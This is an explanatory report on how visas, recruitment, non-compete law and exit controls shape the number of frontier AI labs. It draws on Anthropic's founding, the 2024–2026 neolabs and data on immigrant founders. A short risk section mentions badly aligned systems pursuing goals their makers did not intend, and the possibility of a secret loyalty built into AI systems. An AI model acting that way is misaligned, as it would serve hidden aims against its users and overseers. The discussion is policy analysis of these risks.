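# Immigration, recruitment and exit controls as influences on the number of frontier AI labs

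## What is a frontier AI lab, and how could immigration policy change how many there are?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. New frontier labs usually begin when researchers leave an existing one, and many of those researchers work outside the country where they were born. Governments can therefore affect where researchers work and with whom through visa rules, recruitment programmes, security checks and limits on leaving the country. This may in turn affect how many labs exist and where.

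There is no official list of frontier labs. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI companies, choosing entries by judgement rather than formal criteria. According to its *AI Companies Documentation*, the first version includes only developers whose core business includes training their own models, with priority given to those near the frontier in general-purpose capability or among the most commercially significant. This excludes many firms loosely called "AI companies", including Perplexity, which builds on other firms' models, cloud providers such as Amazon, chip firms such as Nvidia, and sellers of training data such as Scale AI.

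Lawmakers need a firmer test than judgement, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses computing power. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a broad-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators had first set that threshold at $100 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as models grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, when a model could exceed the threshold and still be far behind the best. A definition relative to the best current capability avoids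 this problem but leaves some room for argument about who counts as "near" it.

### Three counts that are easy to confuse

"The number of AI labs" can mean any of three counts, and the largest is more than ten times the smallest.

The largest count is the number of companies founded. The press calls these new labs "neolabs". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, describes them as a new generation of frontier AI companies from the past two years, many founded by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to *当估值变成招聘工具* (新浪科技 [Sina Tech], 2026). Most have no revenue, and some have no product. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives another investor's count of 40-odd companies and $40 billion over three years, which is presumably lower because it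 uses a narrower definition. Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, reports that 112 former DeepMind employees had launched a startup in about a year, but not every startup is a lab.

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, has the closest available count of companies that train their own large models. It draws on Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, and industry produced 87 of the 95 from 2025. The report's chart of developers shows twenty organisations, fifteen of them companies, ranging from OpenAI with 19 models to several with one. Fifteen is a rough figure because Epoch's staff pick the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. The list can therefore miss a company whose large model was not a technical advance, and it can include models that are not especially large.

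Counting only companies at the frontier gives the smallest number. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* credits the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and labs. In late 2026 the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, so Britain has a partial claim on it. China's are Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, if being some months behind still counts as near the frontier. Outside those countries, South Korea's LG AI Research released the largest number of notable models in 2025. It released four, more than Meta, but the number of models a company releases is a poor guide to how good they are.

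Sources disagree on how far behind the Chinese labs are. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top several times since early 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a small gap in score can take months to close. They still conflict on whether a Chinese model has ever led, and the answer depends on which tests one trusts.

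The choice of what to count matters for policy because a visa rule could in principle halve the number of companies founded without changing the number at the frontier.

### Why the number matters for AI risk

More developers make coordination harder. If one system began to look dangerous and the developers wanted to pause, each would need to trust all the others to stop as well, a problem that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) links to any spread of the ability to do frontier work. More developers also mean more chances for one badly aligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each lab ran an independent 5% risk of building one: three labs would together run a risk of 14%, and six labs 26%. Rivalry may also raise the risk at each lab. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential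 Risk*, model an industry with a fixed pool of resources and find that splitting it among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the bar that one more month of delay must clear, in hazard avoided, before a racing lab will accept it:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* the degree to which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and *π* the winner's prize as a share of what the whole industry stands to gain. If one rule bound every lab, the bar would be *r* alone. Otherwise it rises with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. On Gan's inputs, the bar is 0.25% a month under a common rule, 5.0% for two racing labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The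 probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. It stays flat at five because the labs are already putting everything they can into speed. Gan takes the 75% as an assumption from a published scenario, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than their size. If every extra lab adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, though total risk still rises in each case Gan calculates.

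Having fewer developers, however, gives each one more power and makes its mistakes more damaging. When most people and businesses rely on the same two or three models, a flaw in one of them affects a large part of the economy at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) already describes the field as an oligopoly of five companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). It grants that a single project would reduce racing within the West. But there would be no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to outsiders, and it would be easier for someone to build a secret loyalty into those systems. Competition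 can also improve safety when firms probe each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it has very little confidence in this. Economists who worry about crowded races don't conclude that fewer competitors are simply better either. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, because in a small field extra resources can go partly into safety.

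### From people to labs

A new frontier lab requires a pool of experienced researchers. A team of them must leave their employers, secure money and computing power to build the lab, and then keep it at the frontier.

The pool of people with this experience is small because only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. When these people leave, the knowledge they take with them is largely tacit. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is know-how that people pass on by working together and that papers and code do not fully record. Someone who has overseen a training run for months has a feel for which fluctuations in the training curves mean trouble. They know which tricks work on a small model but fail on a large one, and which promising ideas colleagues tried and dropped. Little of this is published, partly because nobody thinks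 to write it down.

Labs also withhold plenty that they could write down. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how much data and time went into training them. Withheld code is secret but not strictly tacit knowledge, since a leak could quickly pass it on. For an outsider, though, secret and tacit knowledge are much the same, because the people who did the work know how it was done and little has been published.

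The importance of experienced staff can be overstated. Chinese labs stay within months of the best American models, which would be hard to explain if know-how spread only when people moved. Some of it must come through papers, openly released models and rediscovery. AI tools may also take over part of what experienced staff now do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If that continues, a small team with good tools might need fewer experienced people, or the know-how might end up built into tools that only the existing labs have.

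A new lab forms only when researchers leave their current employers, and they tend to leave together because each knows only part of the work. Radical Ventures (2026) describes a "breakaway pattern" in which a research team splits from a frontier lab to pursue its own idea and aims to reach the frontier with it.

Investors often back a new lab because of the people in it. Leonis Capital, in the report that 新浪科技 summarises, compares pricing a neolab to auctioning talent that has left the big companies, because investors have little to judge beyond who the founders are and who else will join. For example, Kahn reports that David Silver left Google DeepMind around the start of 2026, had $1.1 billion by April and had a deal for computing power by July.

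These sums are small compared with what the leading labs spend. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion, and training is only part of a lab's costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spread evenly, the $94.3 billion that Leonis counted comes to about $790 million per neolab, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a week. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a newcomer with money can rent some, possibly from a cloud company that runs a rival lab.

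Then the new lab has to keep up with a moving frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. A lab that matches the best model once and then misses a funding round will soon be just another company that trains its own large models.

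### What governments can do along the way

Governments have four main ways to influence where researchers work: entry rules, recruitment, vetting and limits on leaving. All four act on people, so they affect where money and computing power go mostly to the extent that investors follow the researchers. Entry rules, such as visas and residence permits, determine which foreign researchers may work in a country and whether they may stay after quitting a job to start a company. Governments also recruit researchers from abroad with offers that sometimes include money and computing power. Vetting, meaning security checks before someone takes a job or sees sensitive technology, affects who can work at a frontier lab and pick up the tacit knowledge there. Limits on leaving range from an exit ban on one named person to a requirement that staff get approval for every trip abroad. Governments use them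 to try to keep researchers in the country and out of teams that form elsewhere.

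## How do researchers leave one lab and start another?

A spinout is a company started by people who left another in the same field. Among AI labs, it usually begins when a senior researcher resigns and a few close colleagues follow. They raise initial funding on their reputations, rent computing power and train a model. Anthropic, for example, took all of these steps and became one of the leading labs.

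### From OpenAI to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the models that led to ChatGPT. "A handful" of colleagues were going with him to start a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. The parting was publicly friendly. In the same statement, OpenAI gave wider duties to Mira Murati, who left about four years later to found her own lab.

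Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to build AI. He told Fortune (2023) that they had been among the first to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, but thought scale alone was not enough. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that they also worried OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

Counts of Anthropic's founding team differ. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists seven co-founders: Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gives a higher number because it includes early employees. Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, tracked the resignations by name, which ran from December into February. Those who left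 included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks.

These people already knew how to do most of a new lab's work. Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, which included GPT-3, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more size, data and computing power) and training models on human preferences. OpenAI used much the same methods to build ChatGPT, which it released 18 months later.

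Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, five months after OpenAI's statement. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put that at 6.5 times the average Series A, usually a startup's first large round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Anthropic had no product for investors to judge, and Amodei has since said that the founders had no idea how they would make money.

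The money was for research that needs a lot of computing power, so it did not last long. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, mostly from people connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2023 it made large cloud deals with Google and Amazon, which both became investors. Amazon has since committed $8 billion. In deals like these, the cloud company buys a stake in the lab, and the lab spends much of the money renting the cloud company's chips.

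Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests that Anthropic reported. The founders had reached the frontier a little over three years after resigning, and the company still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023.

It would be hard to start another lab like Anthropic on the budget it began with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has now raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times its first round, and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

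### The new labs of 2024 to 2026

The current wave began with Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced it in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months. Many other senior people left OpenAI around that time. By August 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, according to Fortune (2024).

The table gives six of the best-known labs of the wave.

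| Lab | Founders and their last employers | Base | First round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI), with others | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | $1 billion, 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati (OpenAI), with others | San Francisco | about $2 billion, 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus (OpenAI), Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google DeepMind) | San Francisco Bay Area | $300 million, 2025 |
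| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta), with others | Paris | about $1 billion, 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | London | $1.1 billion, 2026 |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher (You.com), Tim Rocktäschel (Google DeepMind), with others | San Francisco and London | at least $500 million, 2026 |

Together, these first rounds come to about $6 billion, less than Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

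New labs were still appearing in late 2026. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel, one of the creators of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, launched a London lab in October. In December, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced a $1.2 billion funding round for Discovery Loop, which he had founded in August with three other former leaders of Google's AI work. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the company received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch, held more than 400 interviews before it had an office, and now has a founding team of 43. The investors include Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a founder's former employer may own part of the new lab.

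Investors sometimes begin courting researchers long before they resign. Kahn describes how this happened with Ineffable Intelligence. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached David Silver in early 2024, about two years before he left Google DeepMind. Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind. Flying Fish was the first investor. By September six more people had joined with the title of co-founder, including Gorham and four people who had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

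Google DeepMind has supplied more founders than any other lab. Radical Ventures counts over 40 who came from there, more than from the other three frontier labs on its list combined. Its counts are rough, and it has a financial reason to be enthusiastic, since it invests in several of these companies and was one of the two lead investors in Discovery Loop. The firm is less optimistic about computing power, which takes well over half of a typical new lab's spending. It thinks a guarantee of enough chips for several years is now harder to get than money.

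By December 2026, none of the six labs in the table had reached the frontier with a model that outsiders could test. Thinking Machines had come closest. In July it released Inkling, a large model trained from scratch, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes as "not the strongest overall model available". A second-generation model followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scored it level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, and predicted that it would become the best openly downloadable model from outside China once the lab released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

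This zero may be weak evidence about the labs' eventual chances, because Anthropic took more than three years to reach the frontier and the oldest lab in the table is two and a half years old. Several of the others are pursuing alternatives to the usual way of matching the leading chatbots. Silver is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. LeCun is betting on models that predict how the physical world behaves, and Periodic on automated laboratory science. Even so, Radical Ventures, which has reason to hope the new labs succeed, expects that most will never reach the frontier.

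Another recent entrant, xAI, has become one of the main American labs. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Because it had the backing of one of the world's richest people, its success is weak evidence of what a team of researchers can do on reputation alone.

### How new labs lose their founders

The freedom that lets researchers start a lab also lets them leave it. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025. Later that year one of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta, which was reportedly offering some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had rehired two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. At least two further departures were reported within a day.

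Accounts of the January split conflict. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her own staff that Zoph had already said he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

Kahn and Goldman give several reasons why new labs struggle to keep people. New labs can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but Google and Meta can pay in cash or in shares that an employee can soon sell. Established labs also have more chips. Some staff at Thinking Machines were reportedly frustrated by an unclear product plan, although a former OpenAI researcher in touch with them thought the departures were mostly about money. The researcher also suggested that OpenAI might have wanted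 to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

Thinking Machines survived and later released its Inkling models. Safe Superintelligence also carried on after Meta hired away its co-founder Daniel Gross, though it had not released a model by January 2026. Inflection AI, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had started in California in 2022, fared worse. It had raised about $1.5 billion, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. The remaining company turned to selling AI software to businesses. Easy movement between employers therefore removes labs as well as creating them, so its net effect on their number is uncertain.

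### Most of these moves cross no border

Anthropic's founders left one San Francisco company and started another there. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records that Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines. All three companies are headquartered in San Francisco. Four of the six labs in the table (Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Periodic and Ineffable) have a base in the same metropolitan area as their main founders' last employers.

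AMI Labs is the clearest exception, because LeCun worked for Meta in New York but put the new company's headquarters in Paris. Recursive Superintelligence drew its founders from both sides of the Atlantic. Google DeepMind's alumni may also move more than these cases suggest, because Chandler found that only a third of their new startups were in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. But DeepMind has many staff in California, so plenty of those founders may never have moved.

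When a researcher resigns from a lab in San Francisco and starts a company there, the rules that apply directly are domestic, above all the law on non-competes, which are contract terms that bar a worker from joining or founding a rival for a time after leaving. Border rules do not apply to such a move, but they can affect who was in the city in the first place, since many founders came from abroad, and whether a researcher whose visa depends on an employer can risk resigning.

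### Non-compete law in four places

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Its law voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. Under a law in force since January 2024, this applies wherever the worker signed the contract. There is an exception for people who sell a business, so a founder whose company is bought by a larger lab can be bound by a non-compete, unlike an ordinary researcher. Employers can also sue over stolen trade secrets, as xAI did in 2025 against an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. But they cannot stop researchers from using the knowledge in their heads to compete, and that includes most tacit knowledge.

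Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma have similar bans. Most other states enforce a non-compete if a court finds its length and scope reasonable, and Florida has allowed terms of up to four years for some well-paid workers since 2025. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rule's failure changed little for frontier labs because most of the American ones are in California.

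British courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than an employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. For senior staff, enforceable non-competes often last six to twelve months. Employers can also use "garden leave", in which a worker who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work and cannot yet start another job. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape these terms.

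The best AI model is overtaken every few months, so a researcher who spends a year at home under a non-compete clause returns with partly outdated knowledge. These clauses have not prevented former DeepMind staff from founding labs in London, although they may have delayed some of the labs or made their first teams smaller. In 2023 the British government proposed capping the clauses at three months, but it never legislated for the cap. In November 2025 it consulted on options that included a complete ban.

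China permits non-competes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. Its Labour Contract Law limits them to two years and requires the employer to pay the worker every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract does not set an amount, courts generally start from 30% of the worker's average pay over the previous year. If the employer is responsible for three months of missed payments, the former employee can ask a court to cancel the restriction. A Chinese lab can therefore keep a researcher out of rival companies for longer than Google DeepMind reportedly does, and more cheaply. Separate exit rules govern whether a researcher may leave China.

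### Do non-competes reduce the number of spinouts?

It is hard to measure the effect of non-competes by comparing California with other places, because California also has more investors, strong universities and a long history of technology companies. Michigan offers a better test, because its law changed, apparently by accident. A 1905 statute had made non-competes unenforceable there until 1985, when legislators repealed it along with other older statutes in a broad reform of competition law. The repeal let employers enforce non-competes, though there is little sign that legislators intended this.

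In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to measure how often inventors in Michigan changed jobs before and after 1985. A patent normally names the inventor and the company that owns it, so an inventor who patents for one company and later for another has probably changed jobs. They compared Michigan inventors with inventors in states that did not enforce non-competes before or after 1985, and adjusted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Job mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The fall was roughly twice as large among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, and among those whose skills were most useful to their current employer.

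Frontier researchers look more like those specialists than like the average inventor. But patent data miss anyone who moves without patenting again, and the study measured moves between employers, most of which do not create a new company. An 8% fall in moves might also reduce spinouts by more than 8%, because several people have to leave together. Suppose seven founders each became 8.1% less likely to leave. The chance of all seven leaving would fall by about 45% if each decided independently and by 8.1% if they always decided as a group, with real teams somewhere in between.

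More recent studies have found similar results. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers' mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) used LinkedIn career histories to study several states that changed how strictly they enforced non-competes. Where enforcement became stricter, fewer people left their jobs and fewer new companies appeared in knowledge-intensive industries. Established companies also invested more, which is a common argument for non-competes.

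Stricter enforcement of non-compete agreements seems to change which spinouts appear as well as how many. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) compared companies whose founders had stayed in their old industry with those whose founders had moved to a different one. States with stricter enforcement had relatively fewer spinouts within the same industry, but those that did form started larger and were more likely to survive, probably because only founders with strong prospects think it worth risking a lawsuit. If AI follows this pattern, non-competes would reduce the number of companies founded more than the number that reach the frontier.

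Some people respond to non-competes by moving away. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that after Michigan began enforcing the contracts in 1985, its inventors became more likely to leave for states that still did not. The effect was strongest among inventors with the most influential patents. A country that tightened its non-compete law to keep researchers at its labs could therefore lose some of the people best able to start new ones, if they were free to leave and another country would let them in.

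## How many lab founders and top researchers came from another country?

About 60% of leading American AI startups have at least one immigrant founder, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025, but the United States now seems to attract fewer new researchers than it did a few years ago.

### Counts of immigrant founders

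Forbes magazine publishes a yearly list of promising AI startups, the AI 50. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports skilled immigration, examined the 2025 list in *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025). It found that 25 of the 42 American companies, or 60%, had at least one immigrant founder. Nine founders came from India and eight from China. Most companies on the list build applications and are not frontier labs.

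*Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson 2026) counts private, venture-backed American companies worth at least $1 billion. There were 775 in April 2026, and 455 of them (59%) had an immigrant founder, up from 55% in 2018 and 2022. The count covers all industries and includes the yogurt maker Chobani. Anderson wrote the study for the National Foundation for American Policy and concludes that more open immigration would produce more startups.

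The share of AI startups with immigrant founders has not changed much since 2019. Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, found that 33 of the 50 companies (66%) on the 2019 Forbes list had at least one immigrant founder, but only 53 of the 125 individual founders (42%) were immigrants. The researchers could not trace the backgrounds of another 13 founders and counted them as native-born, so the true share of founders could be as high as 53%.

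The share of companies with an immigrant founder is higher than the share of founders who are immigrants because a company counts if even one of its founders is an immigrant. If a quarter of all founders were immigrants and founders formed teams of three at random, 58% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder.

Studies also define immigrants differently. Huang and colleagues count anyone who was born, attended high school or started university abroad, and who later studied or worked in the United States. That includes people who arrived as small children. The economists Zhao Jin, Amir Kermani and Timothy McQuade use the first country on a founder's LinkedIn profile, whether for education or work. NBER's *Mixed Immigrant-Native Founding Teams Excel* (2026) summarises their results for almost 91,000 American startups founded between 2000 and 2022. By their definition, 36% of the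 AI startups had an immigrant founder. The gap between 36% and 60% probably comes partly from the definition and partly from the sample, which is not limited to the most promising companies.

The LinkedIn rule would count Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google who came from Moscow at six, as a native because he took his first degree in Maryland. *Native-Immigrant Entrepreneurial Synergies* (Jin, Kermani and McQuade, 2024), however, uses him as an example of an immigrant founder. The LinkedIn rule is still more useful for questions about work visas, because a child's arrival with their parents is little evidence of how a country treats engineers. Anderson's founders include people who arrived as children, such as Al Goldstein, who came from Uzbekistan as a refugee at eight, and Ben Liu, who came from Taiwan at two.

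Most immigrant founders of AI startups in the United States seem to have come as adults, more often to study than to work. Huang and colleagues classed 38 of their 53 immigrant founders (72%) as having come to study and 15 as having come to work. They based this on the earliest public record of each person in the country after high school, so an undergraduate who had grown up there could be counted as having come to study. But 28 of the 38 first appear after their undergraduate years, mostly in master's or doctoral programmes, and few of them probably grew up in the country. Among Anderson's billion-dollar companies, 24% have a founder who first came as an international student.

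### Founders of the frontier labs

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all had immigrant founders. The table gives the best-known ones, with Brin for comparison because Google owns DeepMind.

| Founder | Company | Born in | Arrival in the country where the company began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | OpenAI, xAI | South Africa | At about 21, to study at the University of Pennsylvania |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, then Safe Superintelligence | Soviet Union | At about 26, for research jobs after a PhD in Toronto |
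| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI | Poland | At about 24, for a PhD at New York University |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI | Czechoslovakia | At about 24, for a PhD at Stanford |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | Britain | As an adult, working as a technology journalist |
| Chris Olah | Anthropic | Canada | As a young adult, after leaving university in Toronto |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | New Zealand | In his mid-thirties, for a research post in London |
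| Sergey Brin | Google | Soviet Union | At six, with his parents |

Everyone in the table except Brin arrived as an adult, to study or to work, so a stricter visa system could have kept them out. Musk has said that he went from a J-1 exchange visa to an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Canada's rules mattered too, because Musk, Sutskever and Karpathy moved there as teenagers before going on to the United States. Together with Olah, who is Canadian, they make up four of the six immigrants listed for OpenAI and Anthropic.

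The list is not complete. xAI's founding team of 12 also included Christian Szegedy from Hungary and Zihang Dai from China, among others. The published counts also have gaps. Anderson's table of the most valuable companies leaves out Karpathy and Olah. It gives Sutskever's country as Canada, while IFP gives it as the Soviet Union. Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union, moved to Israel at five and moved to Canada at 16.

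Many of the other founders started their labs in the country where they were born. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were born in the United States, as were Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were born in London, and nearly all the founders of China's main labs were born in China.

### Would the companies exist without their immigrant founders?

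Anderson argues that every co-founder contributes to a startup's success, so few of the 455 companies would exist in the United States if the country had kept out their immigrant founders. If so, America would have fewer than half as many billion-dollar companies. But a founder can contribute a great deal to a company that would have succeeded without them.

Anderson's own breakdown suggests a lower number. Of the 455 companies, 55% (about 250, or 32% of all 775) have only immigrant founders. Another 30% of the 455 have mostly native-born founders, as Anthropic does. If Jack Clark, who worked on policy, had stayed in Britain, the rest of Anthropic's founding team would probably still have left OpenAI and started a company. Safe Superintelligence would have been much less likely to exist without Sutskever.

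A company whose founders are all immigrants might still have been started in another country if they had been kept out. Huang and colleagues describe a founder who had to leave the United States for Canada when he failed to get an H-1B visa. He returned several years later to start another company, which made the Forbes list and still keeps a large part of its operations in Canada. If a blocked founder builds the same lab in Toronto or London, the number of labs in the world doesn't change. Another team might also build something similar in the founder's place.

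The founder counts may also understate the role of immigration. They leave out employees, and a lab with only native-born founders may need foreign-born researchers to reach the frontier. Anderson finds another 158 companies with no immigrant founder but with an immigrant in a senior role, such as chief executive or head of engineering. Adding them raises the share from 59% to 79%. None of these studies can count the people who would have founded companies if they had got a visa.

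Research on mixed teams offers some evidence on how native-born founders do without an immigrant partner. Jin and colleagues find that 42% of startups with an immigrant founder also have a native-born one. Three years after launch, mixed teams had 20% more staff than native-only teams, and immigrant-only teams had 15% more. But founders in mixed teams also had more work experience and more often held degrees from top universities, so they might have done well with any partner.

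To deal with this, the economists compared founders who took the same degree at the same university in different years, and so had different classmates. Native-born founders who happened to study alongside more international students were more likely to start a company with an immigrant. When the native-born share of classmates was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a mixed team was about 7.6 points lower. If classmates affect a startup only through the choice of co-founder, any remaining difference in results comes from having a mixed team. That is a strong assumption, because international classmates might also become employees or introduce investors.

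On this test, mixed teams were 35 percentage points more likely than native-only teams to raise outside money within three years. They also seemed to grow faster. The Cato Institute's *Native-Immigrant Entrepreneurial Synergies* gives the difference in staff as 44%, but that estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 56%. It is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 3% fewer staff to 150% more. Having a mixed team had no clear effect on whether a startup was later bought or listed on the stock market.

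These results suggest that a native-born founder without an immigrant partner often starts a company anyway, but has more trouble funding it. If the same holds for AI, keeping immigrants out would do more to reduce the number of labs with enough money to reach the frontier than the number of companies founded. But the evidence is indirect. The data include only startups that exist, not those that never began. The typical startup with several founders is also a poor model for a lab that raises $1 billion before it has a product, because it had six employees after three years.

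### Researchers who came from China

American labs draw their founders from a pool of researchers, many of whom come from China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, published in 2020. The tracker's researchers picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and looked up all 675 authors. They used the country of each author's undergraduate degree as a rough guide to where that person came from. Among the authors at American institutions, 31% had taken that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe.

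Exactly 100 of the 675 had an undergraduate degree from China and were working or studying at an American institution in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced all 100 in 2025. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. The 87 were made up of 41 people at companies, 40 professors, and six people finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven technology giants, such as Google, Meta or Nvidia.

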